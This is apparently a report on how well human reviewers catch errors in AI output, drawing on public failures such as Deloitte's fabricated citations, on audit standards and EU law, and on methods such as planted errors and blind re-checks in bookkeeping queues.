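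- An appeals officer in Delhi blamed his workload. He had put six non-existent cases into an order after an inspector supplied them, as The Indian Express' *Delhi High Court flags use of ‘hallucinated’, AI-generated rulings* (2026) reports. Nobody established that AI had produced them. The court declined to order disciplinary action because he had retired.
- A tax office in northern India uploaded a GST notice with an AI tool's suggestions for improving the document still attached. The Tribune's *HC quashes GST notice* reports that the state called the upload inadvertent, an explanation the judges rejected.

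The third case is the clearest example of failed sign-off, because anyone who had read the document to the end before uploading it would have seen the suggestions.

The tax authorities in Gujarat responded by issuing statewide instructions that AI may only assist officials. The High Court added that it would treat violations as contempt of court. The risk of contempt gives officials a reason to check citations if someone later looks for false ones.

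### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to assess whether the computer system behind its welfare penalties worked as intended. This was a failure of professional sign-off, the assurance a client pays for when a large firm puts its name on a document. The work did not involve classification.

Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The following month, a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors that a welfare academic had found, according to correspondence the department released. The report cited two books by a legal scholar, one of them in five places, but she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design, although the article was about welfare conditions. Five days after the first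 inquiry, the department forwarded the journalist's further questions about the court cases in the report.

Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. These sound like clerical tasks, which may be why nobody examined the results closely. A false footnote also looks like a genuine one, so a reviewer would have had to look up the source to catch it. The correspondence doesn't show how much time Deloitte's reviewers had.

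According to the department, Deloitte first apologised for poorly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause. The department demanded back its final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and maintained that the changes didn't affect its findings. In October, Deloitte (2025) wrote to apologise and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The original contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, or US$290,000 (Paoli, 2025), so the refund was roughly 22% of the price.

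### Conditions the cases share

| | Volume | Evidence the signer lacked or didn't open | Time | Who first paid for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 62,784 unappealed fraud penalties in under two years | Weeks in which wages were earned, proof of intent | Not reported | Claimants |
| Cigna, as reported | Over 300,000 denials in two months | Patient's file | 1.2 seconds on average | Patients |
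| Indian customs | One order | Text of the cited judgments | Not recorded | The man fined |
| Deloitte | One report | Cited books and cases | Not reported | The department |

Sign-off can fail even when volume is low. The customs order and the Deloitte report were each a single document, important enough to justify hours of checking. The evidence that reviewers lacked time is strong only in the Cigna case, and Cigna disputes that account.

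In all four cases, the automated output looked complete but left out evidence, and someone had to open another record or make an inquiry to find the mistake. A bookkeeper who sees a proposed classification without the invoice has the same problem. Showing the evidence on screen would have helped most at Cigna, where the doctors reportedly never saw the file. It would have helped less in Michigan, because showing the averaged wages would only have made the accusation look better supported.

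In all four cases, the person who signed also faced no immediate consequences for approving the output. Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Appeals and complaints later exposed errors, but they depend on the injured person knowing that something is wrong and having the energy to fight it. The prospect of an appeal therefore gives reviewers little incentive to check the next output, as explained in the theory of why reviewers stop checking.

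These conditions are plausible causes, but four failures aren't enough to prove that they are. Many reviewers with long queues and little time may do adequate work that goes unreported in the news. To test whether a condition matters, a researcher would need to compare the number of errors in review processes that have it with the number in similar processes that don't.

### Why public failures can't give a failure rate

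Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of failures and the total number of approvals, and news reports give neither. Suppose ten failures became public in a year. The total would be 20 if outsiders expose half of all failures, but 10,000 if they expose one in a thousand. The rate would also depend on whether people had approved a million items or a billion.

Which failures become public also depends on who checks the work. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, found false material in two marketing publications that Big 4 firms withdrew in 2026. One was from KPMG (*KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, The Irish Times, 2026) and the other was from EY (*EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*, The Indian Express). Outsiders can check the footnotes in a published report but not a private company's ledger.

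Misclassified payments are much less likely to become public than false citations. A claimant accused of fraud has good reason to object, but nobody is notified when a bookkeeper records staff training as a "software asset". Companies do find some AI errors themselves. In a survey reported in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), more than a quarter of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or external audiences. The scarcity of public bookkeeping cases is therefore weak evidence that human review works in bookkeeping.

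Michigan is a partial exception, because the agency re-examined all the unappealed penalties, not just the ones that made the news. Its review gives an error rate for one set of accusations, but doesn't count fraud that MiDAS failed to flag.

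## Surveys, inspections and professional standards

Surveys and inspections cover far more organisations than the public failures do, but they don't yet show how many of an AI's errors reviewers find. Surveys record what workers say they do, and inspectors mostly look at procedures and documents. Professional standards and laws contain instructions to review AI output or to watch for automation bias, but no minimum detection rate.

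### The survey behind "two-thirds don't check"

The widely repeated claim that two-thirds of workers don't evaluate AI output for accuracy comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people, including 32,352 with jobs, in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

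Employees who used AI reported how often at work they had, among other things, "relied on AI output without evaluating the information".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 34% |
| Rarely | 24% |
| Sometimes, often or very often | 42% |

The two-thirds are the 66% who didn't answer "never", so they include people who had skipped the check only once. Such a figure can be high even if people nearly always check. Someone with a 1% chance of skipping the check on each output has a 63% chance of skipping at least one check in 100 outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

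In the same survey, Gillespie and colleagues also asked a question closer to the claim, about how often employees verify the accuracy of AI output before using it. In response, 56% answered "most of the time" or "always", and only about 4% answered "never". The word "accuracy" may have entered the claim through the short national summaries. The New Zealand summary (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 51% had relied on AI output "without evaluating its accuracy", and the Australian summary (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports 57%.

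Employees probably check less than they report. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may still have understated careless use to look better. Employees also had to decide for themselves what counts as evaluating. A bookkeeper who reads "software asset" and accepts it as plausible might honestly say they evaluated it, even though they would have needed the invoice to see that the payment was for staff training.

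The survey also has little to do with bookkeeping. Nearly three-quarters of the employees who used AI at work used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and only 18% used a system built or customised for their organisation. Asking a chatbot to draft an email is a different task from approving 1,500 proposed ledger accounts. Choi and Xie's survey of 277 accountants is much more relevant, but its published findings cover worries, hours and clients, not how often accountants open the source document.

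Among employees whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported practices such as uploading company information to public AI tools, compared with 56% where the employer had a policy on its use and 33% where there was no policy. A written policy is therefore poor evidence of compliance. The figures don't show that policies encourage these practices, because employers may have written the rules in response to what staff were already doing.

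### What UK inspectors found

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, asked the six largest audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) how they approve automated tools for use in audits. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), the firms did no formal monitoring to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. They mainly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets.

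This doesn't mean that the tools made audits worse. All six firms tested tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output. Such a test can estimate how often the software is wrong (e), but not how many of its errors auditors correct (d) or how many of its correct results they spoil (f). A firm could therefore certify an accurate tool without knowing whether its auditors use it well.

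Only two firms stated a tool's limitations in their certification documents. Others said they put this information in training and guidance. Auditors need it, wherever it appears, to know where a tool tends to fail and check those items more carefully.

Usage targets could discourage good review. If a firm counts how often its auditors use a tool, they have a reason to run it but no added reason to question its results. The FRC recommended that firms develop measures of the tools' effect on quality, partly to identify tools that weren't working as intended.

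The finding is rather old, because the firms answered the FRC's questions in the second quarter of 2024. It covers conventional data analytics as well as AI. At that time, the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids, not to obtain audit evidence. They told the FRC that they were working on better monitoring and on extra checks for AI.

The FRC has since concentrated on guidance. Its *AI in audit* (2025) explains what auditors must record in each audit's file when they use an AI tool, and what the firm may keep centrally. The FRC (2025) called for "proportionate" documentation when it announced the guidance. Later guidance covers generative AI and agents, with examples such as summarising board minutes and reviewing contracts. ACCA, an accountants' professional body, explains in its summary, *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, that firms must use professional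 judgement to decide how much checking each tool needs. The firm and the individual responsible for the audit remain accountable for its quality.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports sustained improvement among the largest firms, although quality still varies between firms and between individual audits. This improvement can't show whether auditors catch more AI errors, because a firm might improve by hiring more staff or taking on simpler clients.

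### How auditors test a management review

Auditors have long had to judge whether somebody else's review works. One such review is a management review control, in which a manager checks figures or transactions for anything unexpected and follows it up. For example, a controller (the person in charge of a company's accounting) might compare each month's spending with the budget.

In 2013, staff at the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), issued an alert because inspectors had frequently found significant deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls. The alert covers the testing of management review controls, among other topics (PCAOB, 2013). The PCAOB (2012) had already listed insufficient training and workload pressure after staff losses among the likely causes of deficiencies in such audits. These documents long predate current AI, but they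 suggest that even professionals find it hard to tell an effective review from an ineffective one.

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for public company audit quality, explains that auditors need evidence of how a review is designed and operates. They also consider its precision, meaning whether it would catch an error large enough to matter. The Center lists six factors that can affect precision, and the questions in the table apply them to a bookkeeper's queue of AI proposals.

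| Factor | Question about the queue |
|---|---|
| Objective of the review | Is the bookkeeper looking for wrong accounts, or only for missing receipts? |
| Level of aggregation | Does the bookkeeper approve single payments or whole groups? |
| Consistency of performance | Does the bookkeeper do the same checks at year end, when the queue is longest? |
| Correlation to relevant assertions | Does the check test the classification, or only the amount and date? |
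| Predictability of expectations | Can the bookkeeper work out the right account independently, for instance from a contract? |
| Criteria for investigation | What makes the bookkeeper open the invoice or ring the client? |

(Assertions are the claims implicit in the accounts, such as that a payment took place and that the company classified it properly.)

The criteria for investigation can determine whether a review finds an error. Suppose a controller compares each account's monthly activity with the previous month's and investigates differences of more than 25,000 dollars. In March, the AI starts recording eight staff-training invoices a month, each for 3,000 dollars, as software assets. The asset account receives 24,000 dollars more than in February, so the controller doesn't investigate. The same error recurs in April, but the difference from March is zero. After a year, the company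 has wrongly capitalised 288,000 dollars without an investigation.

Lowering the threshold to 20,000 dollars would flag the error in March, but it would also lead to more investigations of harmless differences. If the controller still missed the error that month, the lower threshold wouldn't help in April, because the error would have become part of the expected figure. The controller could avoid this problem by basing expectations on something the AI didn't produce, such as a budget or the training department's own records.

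### Testing one AI-filled queue

In the earlier routing example, software classified 10,000 items and sent the 1,500 with the lowest confidence scores to a reviewer. Suppose the reviewer is a bookkeeper who approves or overrides each one, and the controller signs a monthly report stating that the queue is clear.

An auditor would first need to know whether the right items reached the queue. If somebody lowered the cutoff for automatic posting, fewer items would need review, and the bookkeeper would probably welcome the lighter workload. The report would still show that the queue had been cleared, but the controller's signature covers only the items in the report, not the 200 errors that went straight into the ledger.

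The auditor would also need to know what information the bookkeeper used. Many systems extract text from an invoice and show it beside the proposed category. If the software misread "staff training" as "staff tracking", it may propose a software asset, and the text on the screen may appear to support that. A bookkeeper who relies on the extracted text is checking the proposal against the software's own reading of the invoice, so the auditor should find out whether the bookkeeper opened the original.

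Then there is the question of what the bookkeeper did. A signature shows that somebody approved the items. Better evidence would include:

- a record that the bookkeeper opened the invoice before approving the item
- a message asking the client what a payment was for, with the reply
- a reason for each override that refers to a document or fact
- an explanation of why an unusual proposal was acceptable

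The last of these matters because a file that documents only overrides contains no evidence about the approvals, where missed errors remain.

Timestamps in the system log can show that a review was too fast to be effective. If a bookkeeper approved 1,500 items in 50 minutes, they spent an average of two seconds on each, which isn't enough time to open and read an invoice. A slower pace is only weak evidence of a careful review, because the bookkeeper may have left the screen open during lunch.

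A bookkeeper can open an invoice and still classify it incorrectly. To test the outcome as well as the procedure, the auditor can classify some approved items again from the original documents and compare the results.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, a private organisation sponsored by five US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a framework that many companies use to design and assess their internal controls. Its AI recommendations are not law. David Wood, the professor who warned that people given routine tasks "click and click", led the work on COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026).

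COSO recommends treating AI output as a claim that needs evidence, and it names automation bias as a risk. In its example, an agent posts reconciliation matches automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. Other items go to a person, with enough context to review them. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and the company must then test a sample of items. These controls would address the risk of someone lowering the threshold unnoticed so that fewer items need human review.

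COSO also distinguishes reliance on AI from non-reliance. By its definition, management relies on AI if the AI matches journal entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the result using only the AI's output. Management does not rely on it if the AI suggests matches and a responsible person redoes the matching for all the items or a sample. A company that relies on AI needs fuller evidence, including records of the model version and its settings.

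This distinction is useful but depends on what reviewers actually do. If a company's policy requires bookkeepers to redo the AI's work but they approve it without looking, the company is relying on the AI while keeping only the lighter evidence required when it doesn't. Sampling creates a smaller version of the same problem. A reviewer who redoes 50 of 1,500 matches has independent evidence about those 50, but the other 1,450 still depend on the AI.

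COSO's example measures for automated posting include how long exceptions wait and how often people override or reverse entries. These measures don't give a detection rate, because a short wait may mean that staff are efficient or careless, and an override may correct an error or create one. COSO also recommends periodically redoing reconciliations by hand, testing AI on prepared sets of items and having people check samples of transactions. A company could use the hand-checked samples to measure d and f if it kept the AI's original proposals.

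One of COSO's examples shows why a company may need to review totals as well as individual proposals. An AI system recorded accrued expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier changed from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly accrual. The accounting team noticed when it compared figures at month-end. A bookkeeper reviewing a queue of proposals couldn't have caught the error, because the missing accrual never appeared there. A review of totals can reveal a missing entry, although it can miss a few small misclassifications, as with the training invoices.

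### Automation bias in professional standards

The international standard ISA 220 (Revised) makes the partner in charge of an audit responsible for managing its quality, including directing, supervising and reviewing the team's work. Its explanatory material lists automation bias among the tendencies that can weaken professional scepticism, and suggests remedies such as involving more experienced staff. The standard binds auditors in countries that have adopted it, but auditors of US-listed companies follow PCAOB standards instead.

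In the workflow described earlier, ISA 220 applies to the external auditor at the last step, not to the bookkeeper who reviews proposals. The international ethics code for accountants covers more of the workflow because it also applies to professional accountants employed by companies. The code also warns about automation bias. Since December 2024, it has required accountants to determine, before using a technology's output, whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. National bodies decide how to adopt the code, and a bookkeeper who belongs to no professional body may not have to follow it.

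Knowing about automation bias may help a reviewer who has time and access to the invoice, but it does much less for one who has neither. Warning accountants about the bias could also do harm, because those determined to avoid it might override more of the AI's correct proposals.

### Credit scores in the European Union

EU law on credit scoring goes further than these standards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

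The Act treats AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Company credit scores and software that chooses ledger accounts fall outside this category. The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lenders therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 14.

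EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how this restriction applies to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

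The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. So having an employee sign each refusal may not exempt a lender from the restriction. Automated decisions are still lawful in some circumstances, for instance when the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant must then have safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

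The ruling concerns the score's influence, not its accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan experiment suggests that overriding an accurate score more often makes decisions worse when loan officers have no information that the AI lacks, even though it could make the officers appear more independent. A lender that wants meaningful human involvement has to give officers relevant facts that the score leaves out, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment.

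### A documented review can still miss most errors

How well a firm documents its reviews can differ greatly from how accurate they are. Suppose the hasty reviewer from the routing example works at Firm A, which records a signature and a time for every item, and the careful reviewer works at Firm B, which keeps only the final categories.

Firm B has the better review, leaving 114 errors in its queue compared with 246 at Firm A, but it would struggle to show an auditor that the review happened or that it will continue when the careful bookkeeper leaves. Firm A can prove that its review took place, so an inspector who looked only for signatures would prefer Firm A.

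Firm B would still benefit from keeping the AI's original proposals alongside the final categories, because it could then measure its reviewer's performance with a blind re-check. Firm A's signatures can't replace the re-check, because a reviewer signs a missed error in the same way as a correct proposal.

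## Testing and correcting a review process in use

A firm can measure how well its review works by planting known errors in the queue and by having a second expert classify a sample of finished entries blind. Both tests take staff time, so managers may prefer the figures their software already records, mainly the override rate and the time spent per item. Those figures can justify a closer look, but they can't show how many errors reviewers missed.

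### Override rates and review times

Suppose a bookkeeper overrides 3% of the proposals in a queue. The override rate combines the share of proposals that are wrong (e), the detection rate (d) and the wrongful change rate (f):

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

(This leaves out cases where the bookkeeper replaces one wrong category with another.) Very different reviews can produce the same 3%.

| Proposals wrong (e) | Detection rate (d) | Wrongful change rate (f) | Override rate | Errors left per 1,000 items |
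|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% | 170 |
| 3% | 0% | 3.1% | 3% | 60 |

The first bookkeeper is perfect, the second misses most errors, and the third doubles the number of errors.

An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous. Lijo had AI reviewers check short financial briefs against company filings. In one test, the reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and changed nothing, because the drafts contained no errors. In another, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewer had been told that only 3% did. In 29 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer checked nothing and changed nothing.

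Review times are a little more informative. A bookkeeper who clears 1,500 items in two hours spends an average of 4.8 seconds on each. If opening and reading an invoice takes 30 seconds, they can have read at most 240 of the 1,500. That doesn't prove that errors got through, because the software may have been right, or the bookkeeper may have recognised most of the items as regular monthly bills.

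The low-prevalence effect also makes trends in review times and override rates hard to interpret. People searching for rare targets also clear target-free items faster and raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. If the same happens in bookkeeping, better software will lead to faster reviews and fewer overrides, even if reviewers are also becoming less careful. A manager who sees both figures fall can't tell how much of the change comes from the software.

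### Planting errors in a live queue

Someone other than the reviewer plants an error by choosing an item whose correct category is certain and replacing the software's proposed category with a wrong one. The reviewer then handles the item like any other. If the reviewer corrects 45 of 60 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%.

A test with 60 errors is precise enough to distinguish a careful review from a careless one, but not to rank individual staff. If three bookkeepers each review 20 of the errors and one corrects 15, the 95% confidence interval for that person's correction rate runs from about 53% to 89%.

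The detection rate can depend heavily on which errors a firm plants. Obvious errors, such as office rent classified under "Vehicle expenses", will produce a higher rate than subtle ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts clearly disagreed with 29% of the wrong ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Lijo's AI reviewers caught 89% of errors that copied another company's figure, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

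Real mistakes by the software are a better source of planted errors. Past corrections supply some, but only those that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot. The firm should add errors that blind re-checks have found among approved items. Each planted error should have a confidence score typical of the software's wrong proposals and supporting documents that show the right answer. Without those documents, a missed error may only mean the reviewer had no way to find it.

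The firm should count an error as found only if the reviewer enters the right category. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a wrong AI rating without revising their own. That may have been sensible if their own rating was already right, but a bookkeeper who doubts the label "software asset" and still approves it leaves the error in the ledger.

Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners see a message when they have detected or missed a projected image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

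A bookkeeping system could use the same kind of immediate message to keep planted errors out of the accounts:

1. The software marks the planted item in a field the reviewer can't see and blocks it from posting.
2. After the reviewer's decision, a message reveals that the error was planted.
3. The software restores the original proposal and returns the item for ordinary review.
4. The firm excludes the planted version from the data used to retrain the software, which might otherwise learn the wrong category.
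5. Before closing the month, somebody confirms that every planted item has been restored.

Planting errors can also change the behaviour it measures. Airports use this effect deliberately when they project images of threats into X-ray scans of baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the projected images as a way to make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise seldom receive. Adding 60 errors to a queue of 1,500 proposals makes little difference if 20% of the proposals are already wrong. But if only 1% are wrong, it raises the error rate to about 5%, and reviewers may become more alert than usual. A firm that wants to know its ordinary detection rate should spread the 60 errors over several months.

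*Human review*, part of a data protection audit toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for making sure that human input into AI decisions is meaningful. The toolkit covers decisions about people, so it applies more naturally to loans than to ledger accounts.

### Blind re-checks

In a blind re-check, a second expert works from the original documents. If the expert re-checks 300 randomly chosen approved items and finds no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate among approved items is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

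Disagreement can occur even when the reviewer was right, because an expert who misclassifies 2% of items would disagree with about six of 300 correct entries. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements under the firm's written policy, again without knowing who chose which category.

A random sample of items is also a poor check on large payments, because it may not include any. A firm that cares about the amount misclassified can sample by value instead, giving every dollar the same chance of selection. A $600,000 software purchase is then 2,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a $300 printer. If the firm samples 300 individual dollars this way and all are in the right account, it can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the total value is in the wrong one. The share of items in the wrong account could still be much higher, since many small items could be misclassified.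 In practice, a firm could re-check every item above a certain amount and take a random sample of the rest.

The sample also has to include items that were not sent for review, because better flagging can't reveal types of error the software can't recognise. In the food assistance simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, reviewing flagged cases alone brought only 21 jurisdictions to their target, even when the AI flagged every error it could in principle detect. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27.

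### Estimating the errors left in a month's ledger

Suppose software classifies 10,000 items, posts 8,500 without review and sends 1,500 to a bookkeeper, who approves 1,320 and overrides 180. The firm also plants 60 errors, not included in these counts, and the bookkeeper corrects 45 of them. A second expert then re-checks all the overrides and random samples of the approved items and the items posted without review.

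| Group | Items | Re-checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the bookkeeper | 1,320 | 300 | 15 | 66 |
| Overridden by the bookkeeper | 180 | 180 | 18 | 18 |
| Posted without review | 8,500 | 300 | 6 | 170 |
| Total | 10,000 | 780 | 39 | 254 |

About 254 items, or 2.5%, are in the wrong account. According to the re-check, 162 of the overrides corrected errors and the other 18 replaced correct proposals. The queue therefore began with about 228 errors, of which the bookkeeper corrected 162 (71%) and missed about 66. The bookkeeper also wrongly changed 18 of about 1,272 correct proposals, a wrongful change rate of 1.4%.

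The planted errors provide a separate estimate of how many errors remain. If the 162 corrections were 75% of the real errors in the queue, there were 216 to begin with and 54 remain. That is close to the re-check's figure of 66, so the planted errors seem to have been about as hard to find as the real ones. If the estimate from the planted errors had been 10, the firm would have had reason to suspect that they were too easy to find.

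The largest uncertainty is in the items nobody reviewed. Six errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with about 80 to 360 errors among all 8,500 unreviewed items. If the firm has time for more re-checks, it should do them on these items. The 780 re-checks in this example would take 39 hours at three minutes each, so a small firm might run the test once or twice a year.

### Which result shows rubber-stamping

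Suppose instead that the bookkeeper corrects only 3 of 60 planted errors, though the invoices would have revealed all 60, and that the re-check finds the approved items are wrong about as often as the software's original proposals. The review then isn't separating right proposals from wrong ones. If the system log shows that the bookkeeper approved nearly all the missed errors without opening the invoice, the bookkeeper is rubber-stamping.

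The log matters because a bookkeeper who approved 57 errors after opening all 60 invoices has a different problem from one who left them unopened. The first may have strong automation bias or know the rules poorly. In three groups of reviews in Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. People may behave differently, but before deciding what to change, a firm could sort its own missed errors by whether the reviewer had opened the invoice.

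### Judging before seeing the proposal

One correction is to hide the software's proposal until the reviewer has chosen a category. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. In earlier research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative AI conversations, such steps reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. However, three forcing interventions failed in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

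*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research showing that the designs that reduce overreliance most are often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome. If bookkeepers must enter a category before seeing the software's answer, one with a long queue might enter any plausible category just to reveal it.

Having reviewers judge each item before they see the AI's classification would add 25 hours to a queue of 1,500 items if it took one extra minute per item. A firm could limit this step to large payments and new suppliers, where an independent opinion is most useful. None of this evidence comes from tasks in which people choose ledger accounts.

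### Source documents and explanations

Showing the invoice beside the proposal is meant to make checking easier, and the closest evidence for this concerns explanations. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that an invoice with the relevant line highlighted would help more than a link to a 40-page contract. Lijo's model leads to a similar prediction, which he lists as untested.

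The software also has to find the right document. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) tested two search methods on 18 figures from three banks' annual reports. Both methods ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. A reviewer who opened only the first result would have seen the wrong page for the other five. Even the right page may not support the proposal.

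Showing reviewers an explanation of the software's reasoning is less certain to help. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 members of the public judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants made a first judgment, saw an AI's classification and then made a final decision. The researchers had manipulated the AI's inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Of the participants, 102 also saw how each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

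On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. They had all recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, so judging first did not by itself stop them from adopting the AI's errors.

The researchers then examined how transparent participants thought the AI was. Perceived transparency had two opposing associations with adopting wrong answers:

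| Path from perceived transparency to adopting wrong answers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through seeing the AI as responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can help people evaluate an answer while also making them trust the AI more and feel less responsible. This is plausible, but their experiment is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. It randomised who saw an explanation but not who found the AI transparent. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the tasks, so following its advice may have led them to judge it more favourably. The correlation between receiving explanations and adopting wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

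Perceived transparency also had almost the same total association with adopting right answers (+0.174). People who see the AI as more transparent seem to rely on it more in general, which is harmful when the AI is wrong half the time but could be useful when it is wrong on 3% of items. In the lending experiments by Wang and colleagues, seeing the algorithm's rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective. The firm therefore needs to test explanations on its own queue. The car experiment has limited relevance here because its participants weren't experts and had no documents to consult.

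### Workload limits

European rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review of cabin baggage, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images, according to CASRA's aviation security newsletter *Science Security* (2018). The rule shows that regulators take fatigue seriously, but neither it nor the lending evidence on busy hours establishes whether the same limit would help bookkeepers.

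The ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, which is probably a better place to start than regular breaks. Checking 1,500 items at 90 seconds each takes 37.5 hours. If a firm allows only two hours, reviewers can't check the documents for every item, even with regular breaks. The firm has to provide more time or send fewer items for review, and then re-check the items it no longer sends.

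### Named responsibility and a second reviewer

Naming the person responsible for each entry takes little effort, and two experiments indirectly support it. In the experiment with the fictional "AI employee", managers whose firms list AI agents on the organisation chart took less responsibility and found fewer errors. In the car experiment, participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI adopted more of its wrong answers. But neither experiment tested naming a responsible person as a remedy. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users on screen that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify accepting the AI's advice, but both proposals are untested. Being named also gives reviewers little reason to check entries if nobody looks for errors afterwards, so naming them would probably work best alongside blind re-checks.

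A second reviewer finds some errors that the first one misses, though fewer than if their mistakes were independent, as Panko's spreadsheet groups showed. Even with independent mistakes, the benefit depends on how many proposals in the queue are wrong. If two bookkeepers each find 70% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct proposals, and the firm accepts any change that either makes, then with independent mistakes they together find 91% of errors and wrongly change about 4% of correct proposals.

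| Errors left in a queue of 1,500 | No review | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of proposals wrong | 300 | 114 | 75 |
| 2% of proposals wrong | 30 | 38 | 61 |

The second reviewer helps in the first queue but does further damage in the second queue. The firm can limit that damage by asking a third person to settle disagreements instead of accepting every change the second reviewer makes. It should also hide the first decision from the second reviewer, as in a blind re-check.

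### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check work without fatigue, but it can raise so many false alarms that people stop reading them. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a set of financial statements was consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the error-free statements. One run had no false alarms on 43 error-free statements and found 79% of the planted errors when figures were rounded as in real accounts.

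Even that model might not help with classification, because checking whether totals agree, like reconciliation, doesn't detect an amount recorded in the wrong account. To find that error, the checker would have to read the invoice and choose a category itself.

Tests on research papers resemble bookkeeping less, but they involve more reading for meaning. An AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 83% of the problems it reported in another set of papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, and combining several systems' reports would also combine their false alarms.

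These results suggest using a second AI from a different developer to choose items for human review, rather than to correct the first AI's classifications. If the two systems disagree about an item that would have skipped human review, a person classifies it. This won't catch cases where both systems make the same mistake, so the blind re-check still has to include items on which they agreed.

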